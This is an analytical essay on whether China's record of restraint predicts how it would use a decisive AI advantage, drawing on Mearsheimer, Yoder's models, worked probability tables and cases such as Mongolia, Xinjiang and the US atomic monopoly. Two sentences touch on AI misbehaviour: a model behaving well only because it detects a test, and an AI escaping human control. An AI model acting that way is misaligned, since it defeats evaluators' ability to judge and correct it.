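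In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The new term requires no concession from China. Honest use of the channel could be better evidence of its intentions, because a government that reports an accident reveals what its systems can do. Beijing's record with such channels is poor. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

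The two leaders met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

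A strict version of the military promise would require China to give up more than the nuclear one. The PLA wants AI partly for its speed, and waiting for an officer to approve each attack would sacrifice much of that. But a commander could be "involved" just by approving a plan for 10,000 drones in the morning and leaving the rest to the machines. Chinese diplomats have used definitions to limit a commitment before. At UN talks in Geneva in 2018, they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but their definition covered only weapons that few armies would want. Among other things, a weapon would qualify only if nobody could stop it once it had started.

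Both military promises are about war between states, so China could keep them fully and still equip its domestic police with robots that can make arrests without anyone's approval.

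## Can China's conduct so far predict what it would do with far more power?

The party has never held power that nobody could resist. It fought the American army in Korea and faced the American navy off Taiwan, and for most of the past forty years it has needed foreign customers and technology. Its restraint in those years could mean that it wants little from other countries, or that it wanted more but would have lost too much by trying to get it. A decisive AI advantage would remove the second reason for restraint but not the first, so any forecast from China's record depends on how much of the restraint each reason explains.

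### Do aims grow with power?

The best-known theory that states' aims grow with their power is offensive realism. Mearsheimer (2010), in *The Gathering Storm*, applies it to China. He starts from three premises: no world government protects states from one another, every great power has weapons it could use to attack, and nobody can know what another government will want in ten years. He concludes that the safest course for a state is to be much stronger than everyone nearby. A great power that can dominate its region will therefore try to, and will then stop any other power from dominating a region of its own.

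Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks this applies to countries of any ideology. He says the Chinese are no more principled than Americans, no less nationalistic and no less concerned about survival. He gives China's peaceful record almost no weight, because in 2010 China lacked the forces to cause much trouble. In The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?* he argues that we must rely on theory because we have few facts about the future.

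His forecast is milder than many people who cite him seem to realise. He expects China to push American forces out of Asia and set limits on what its neighbours may do, much as the United States has done in Latin America under the Monroe Doctrine, its nineteenth-century warning to European powers to stay away. He thinks China is unlikely to launch a campaign of conquest, and he considers world domination virtually impossible for anyone, mainly because armies have trouble crossing oceans.

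A decisive AI advantage might let China overcome the oceans that limit how far great powers can project force. Mearsheimer's theory, offensive realism, would then predict that China would seek worldwide hegemony, because he says the ideal position for any great power is to dominate the whole system. But in this theory states act out of fear, and a state that nobody could threaten would have little to fear except a new rival. Offensive realism therefore gives good reason to expect the party to block foreign AI projects, but hardly any reason to expect it to govern distant countries such as Brazil.

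Events since 2010 provide a partial test of Mearsheimer's predictions. As he expected, China has pressed its claims at sea, and Japan and India have moved closer to the United States. But he also expected Russia to help contain China, and it became China's partner instead. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, he says his theory explains about 75 percent of global relations and hopes China's rise will fall in the other 25 percent.

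The usual illustration is America's rise, which Panickssery cited against his own argument. In 1895 the United States already had the world's largest economy but an army of fewer than 30,000 men. Within ten years it had taken the Philippines and Puerto Rico, annexed Hawaii, and helped Panama break away from Colombia so that it could dig a canal there.

Before 1895, though, the United States had already taken about half of Mexico's territory and driven Native Americans off most of the continent. Mearsheimer quotes Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who said that no people in the nineteenth century could equal America's record of "conquest, colonization, and territorial expansion". The country's treatment of people too weak to resist was a better guide to what it did next than its caution towards Europe.

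The British also misjudged America in the other direction. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) describes how hard it was for them to tell whether a rising United States, which protected its industries with tariffs, shared their preference for open trade. A country that wants open trade may still keep its own tariffs while another country maintains the open trading system. The United States took over that role after 1945, when Britain could no longer fill it.

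### Hiding and biding

In the early 1990s China's leaders adopted the slogan *taoguang yanghui*, usually translated as "hide your strength, bide your time". People generally credit it to Deng, though his successor Jiang Zemin may have coined the exact phrase. Doshi has argued, including at Brookings, that China followed it only while American power looked overwhelming.

Dai Bingguo, then China's most senior diplomat, officially denied that China's peaceful policy was a smokescreen until it grew strong enough, calling the idea "groundless suspicion" in *Adhere to the Path of Peaceful Development* (2010). He said the slogan meant only that China should be modest and not seek to lead others, and that the policy would not change in 1,000 years. He also said China would never follow a Monroe Doctrine, though Mearsheimer had predicted four months earlier that it would.

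Dai also argued from the centuries when China was strong, writing that it never sought expansion in its heyday and that the fifteenth-century admiral Zheng He took porcelain, silk and tea abroad, not war. China's conduct in those centuries is the right kind of evidence, but Dai's account of it is wrong. Zheng He's men fought in Sri Lanka around 1411 and took a king back to China, Ming armies occupied Vietnam for twenty years, and the Qing conquered Xinjiang in the 1750s. Strong dynasties also accepted tribute from Korea and left its kings in charge. The party could therefore find precedents for either conquest or restraint in China's imperial past.

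Yoder explains why a hostile state would hide its aims while it is weak. If it acted on them then, stronger countries would contain it and it might never become strong, so it does better to behave well, keep its trade and act later from a better position. Hostile and friendly states may therefore behave alike while others could still stop them. Yoder applies this to the early 2000s, when China had shown no significant wish to overturn the American-led order, but cooperating with that order was also making China rich. AI researchers face the same problem when they test a model, since it may behave well only because it detects the test.

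Friendly states also struggle to prove that they are friendly. The most convincing signals include cutting the army or depending heavily on a rival's goods, and either would leave a country vulnerable to other states as well as to the rival. China's refusal to make such gestures is therefore only weak evidence of hostile aims.

### Could anything count against the theory?

If peaceful conduct is taken as evidence that China is biding its time, and aggressive conduct as evidence that it has stopped, then no conduct could count against the theory, and the theory can't predict how China will act. By the same reasoning, Costa Rica's peaceful conduct would be evidence that it secretly wants to conquer other countries.

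In RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022), a reply to Mearsheimer, Scobell and He accept that China's ambitions might become dangerous but argue that nobody knows enough to be certain how they will develop. They add that if Washington infers the worst from China's growing strength, it may bring about the hostility it fears. They think Beijing makes the same mistake when it infers American aims from American bases and alliances.

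The hiding argument can be tested if its supporters say when the hiding should stop. A state that behaves well only because others could punish it should behave worse wherever they can't. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) models this idea mathematically. In the model, when a declining power withdraws from a region, a hostile rising state is tempted to overturn the order there. If the rising state still cooperates, its cooperation is much stronger evidence about its intentions than it was before the withdrawal.

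*The Uncertainty of Decline* proposes a second method, which is to offer limited opposition even to a state that cooperates. Good behaviour then brings a smaller reward, so a hostile state has less reason to fake it.

### How much is restraint worth?

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether China was weak when it showed restraint. Of 100 possible Chinas, 50 have limited aims and 50 have aims that grow with power. While weak, 45 of the first group show restraint, and so do 35 of the second, because hiding their aims is in their interest. Seeing restraint from a weak China should therefore raise belief in limited aims only from 50 to 56 percent (45 of 80).

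Now suppose the restraint occurs somewhere that China already dominates. A China with limited aims would hold back with probability 0.9, but one with growing aims would hold back with probability 0.3. This evidence alone raises belief in limited aims to 75 percent. If the two kinds of restraint are independent, together they raise it to about 79 percent.

| Change to the example | Belief after restraint while weak | After restraint where China dominates | After both |
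|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 75% | 79% |
| Start at 25% belief in limited aims | 30% | 50% | 56% |
| Start at 80% | 84% | 92% | 94% |
| A China with growing aims hides perfectly while weak (0.9, not 0.7) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| It also often hides where it dominates (0.6, not 0.3) | 56% | 60% | 66% |

Someone who accepts Mearsheimer's 75 percent as stated might start from the second row, and would end up close to even odds after considering both kinds of restraint.

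A single clear failure by China to hold back in a place it dominated would outweigh a good deal of restraint. In the original example, the probability of such a failure is 10 percent if China's aims are limited and 70 percent if they are growing. If the two were considered equally likely beforehand, one such failure would lower the probability of limited aims from 50 percent to about 13 percent.

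Whether the cases are independent of one another matters just as much. China has settled most of its land borders on mild terms, but the party had similar motives in many of those settlements, including its need for help against unrest, so together they should count for little more than one. Counting ten of them separately, at three to one each, would make limited aims 59,000 times as likely as growing aims, which is absurd.

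### Places where Beijing already dominates

Mongolia may be the best test abroad of how China treats a much weaker neighbour. It has about 3.5 million people, sells most of its exports to China and has had no Russian garrison since 1992. Beijing could have cited Qing rule, which lasted until 1911, to claim the country, but it recognises Mongolia's independence. Mongolians have held competitive elections since 1990.

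When the Dalai Lama visited Mongolia in November 2016, China called off talks on a loan and imposed new fees on goods crossing the border. The next month, Mongolia's foreign minister expressed regret and said the government would not invite the Dalai Lama again, so the party got what it wanted without interfering in Mongolia's elections.

Other small neighbours have fared worse. Laos borrowed heavily from China and in 2021 gave a company with a Chinese majority owner a 25-year concession to run much of its power grid. Since about 2016 China has built more than 20 villages and outposts on land that Bhutan, a country of fewer than 800,000 people, considers its own. Bhutan is the most worrying of these cases, because China is taking land from a country that poses no threat to it.

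Even these are imperfect tests. Beijing could overpower Mongolia, but seizing it would alarm Russia and drive others towards Washington, leaving Beijing facing more countries than it could overpower. A party biding its time would therefore also leave Mongolia alone, which makes the last row of the table more realistic than the first. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that the party has limited aims should move to perhaps 60 percent because of its restraint towards small neighbours, before subtracting anything for Bhutan.

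Beijing showed less restraint in Hong Kong as it had less to lose by abandoning it. The territory's economy was about 18 percent the size of the mainland's in 1997 and less than 3 percent by 2020. In 2003, after about 500,000 people marched against a national security bill, the city's government withdrew it. In 2020 Beijing imposed its own national security law. The unrest of 2019 was far more serious than the 2003 march, so having less to lose isn't the whole explanation, but this is the nearest thing in the party's record to hiding its strength and biding its time.

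Xinjiang shows that power alone doesn't determine when restraint ends. The party had controlled the region since 1949 and for decades could have detained Uyghurs in huge numbers, but it began the mass detentions only in 2017. The shift took months and followed deadly attacks, the arrival of a harsher regional leader and the spread of new surveillance tools.

The party has acted differently in these places because it claims the right to govern Hong Kong and Xinjiang and saw a threat to its rule there. Neither is true of Mongolia. The crackdowns barely help to distinguish limited aims from growing ones, because a party with limited aims would have ordered them too. If the chance of that was 90 percent, and 95 percent for a party with growing aims, then someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of limited aims only from 50 to 49 percent. But the crackdowns are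 strong evidence of how the party treats people it both controls and fears.

For Australians, then, it matters most whether the party would come to see events in Australia as a threat to its rule. It probably wouldn't see an Australian newspaper as a threat, but it might see an Australian laboratory close to building superintelligence as one.

### America's nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It used two on Japan, occupied the country, drafted a new constitution for it and ended the occupation in 1952. It stopped sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. During the Berlin blockade, it sent bombers to Britain as a signal to Moscow. It secretly spent money to keep communists from winning Italy's 1948 election.

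But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its atomic monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control. President Truman did neither, and he let the armed forces shrink from 12 million people to about 1.5 million. The Philippines became independent in 1946, as Congress had promised. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and in China in 1949.

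The American atomic monopoly is the best historical answer to the reader of Panickssery's essay who thought that a country with a monopoly on superintelligence would obviously take over the world. It shows that a government can hold a terrible weapon that no rival has and decline to conquer with it. But the monopoly was much weaker than a decisive AI advantage, and it never gave Truman the option of an easy and certain victory. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. In 1949 an American military study concluded that dropping the planned number of bombs on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

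He also thought he had more time. Shortly before news of the Soviet test reached Washington, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and Congress controlled the money. Xi doesn't face elections, and if his army were made of machines, he wouldn't face pressure from soldiers' families to bring it home.

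The United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse and then spent four decades as a target for Soviet missiles. If the Chinese Communist Party believed it had a similar lead in AI and could keep it safely, it might see Truman's choice as a mistake and decide not to repeat it.

### Would the United States pass the same test?

If past conduct predicts how a country would use overwhelming power, that applies to the United States too. Mearsheimer pointed out in 2010 that the United States had been at war for 14 of the 21 years since the Cold War ended, and that a Chinese leader who studied this record would conclude that the United States was dangerous.

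Counting wars is a little unfair to the United States, since it has been able to fight on other continents and China has not. How each treats weak neighbours is a better comparison, but it hardly favours the United States, which helped to overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954 and invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, though it didn't annex any of them. Mearsheimer expects China to act in roughly the same way in Asia.

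*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online post by someone who is neither a Chinese nor an American citizen, asks why a foreigner should prefer AI that serves the American government. Some commenters cite the party's conduct in Hong Kong and Xinjiang. Others say that American elections, courts and newspapers could stop a leader from misusing AI, and that voters can change the government's direction every four years. Another notes that Xi has spoken against "welfarism", which makes it less likely that the party would share AI's wealth more equally.

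The argument about elections and courts is the strongest, because it doesn't assume Americans are better people. But those checks protect Americans far better than foreigners, who can't vote and have few rights in American courts. A poor American record would also make the alternative look worse without making the party any less dangerous.

### If AI changes its owner

All these comparisons assume that the party would still be in charge and would want roughly what it wants now. Bauschard objects that Amodei imagines "a technological revolution without a corresponding political revolution", and the same objection applies to these comparisons.

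The party's intentions would hardly matter if the AI escaped human control. Even an obedient AI could change what the party wanted, because leaders who consulted it on every decision might gradually adopt its judgments, or power might pass to the people who ran it. The party's aims have also changed without AI, as they did after Mao's death.

The objection weakens the evidence from China's past but does not make it worthless. Suppose someone is 79 percent confident that the party has limited aims, as in the original example, but thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI would change the party so much that its past would be no guide to its conduct. If they would return to even odds in that case, their overall confidence should fall to 71 percent. If they put the chance of such a change at 70 percent, their confidence should fall to 59 percent. The objection also weakens alarming evidence,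 so anyone who uses it to dismiss China's restraint towards Mongolia must also give less weight to what the party did in Xinjiang.
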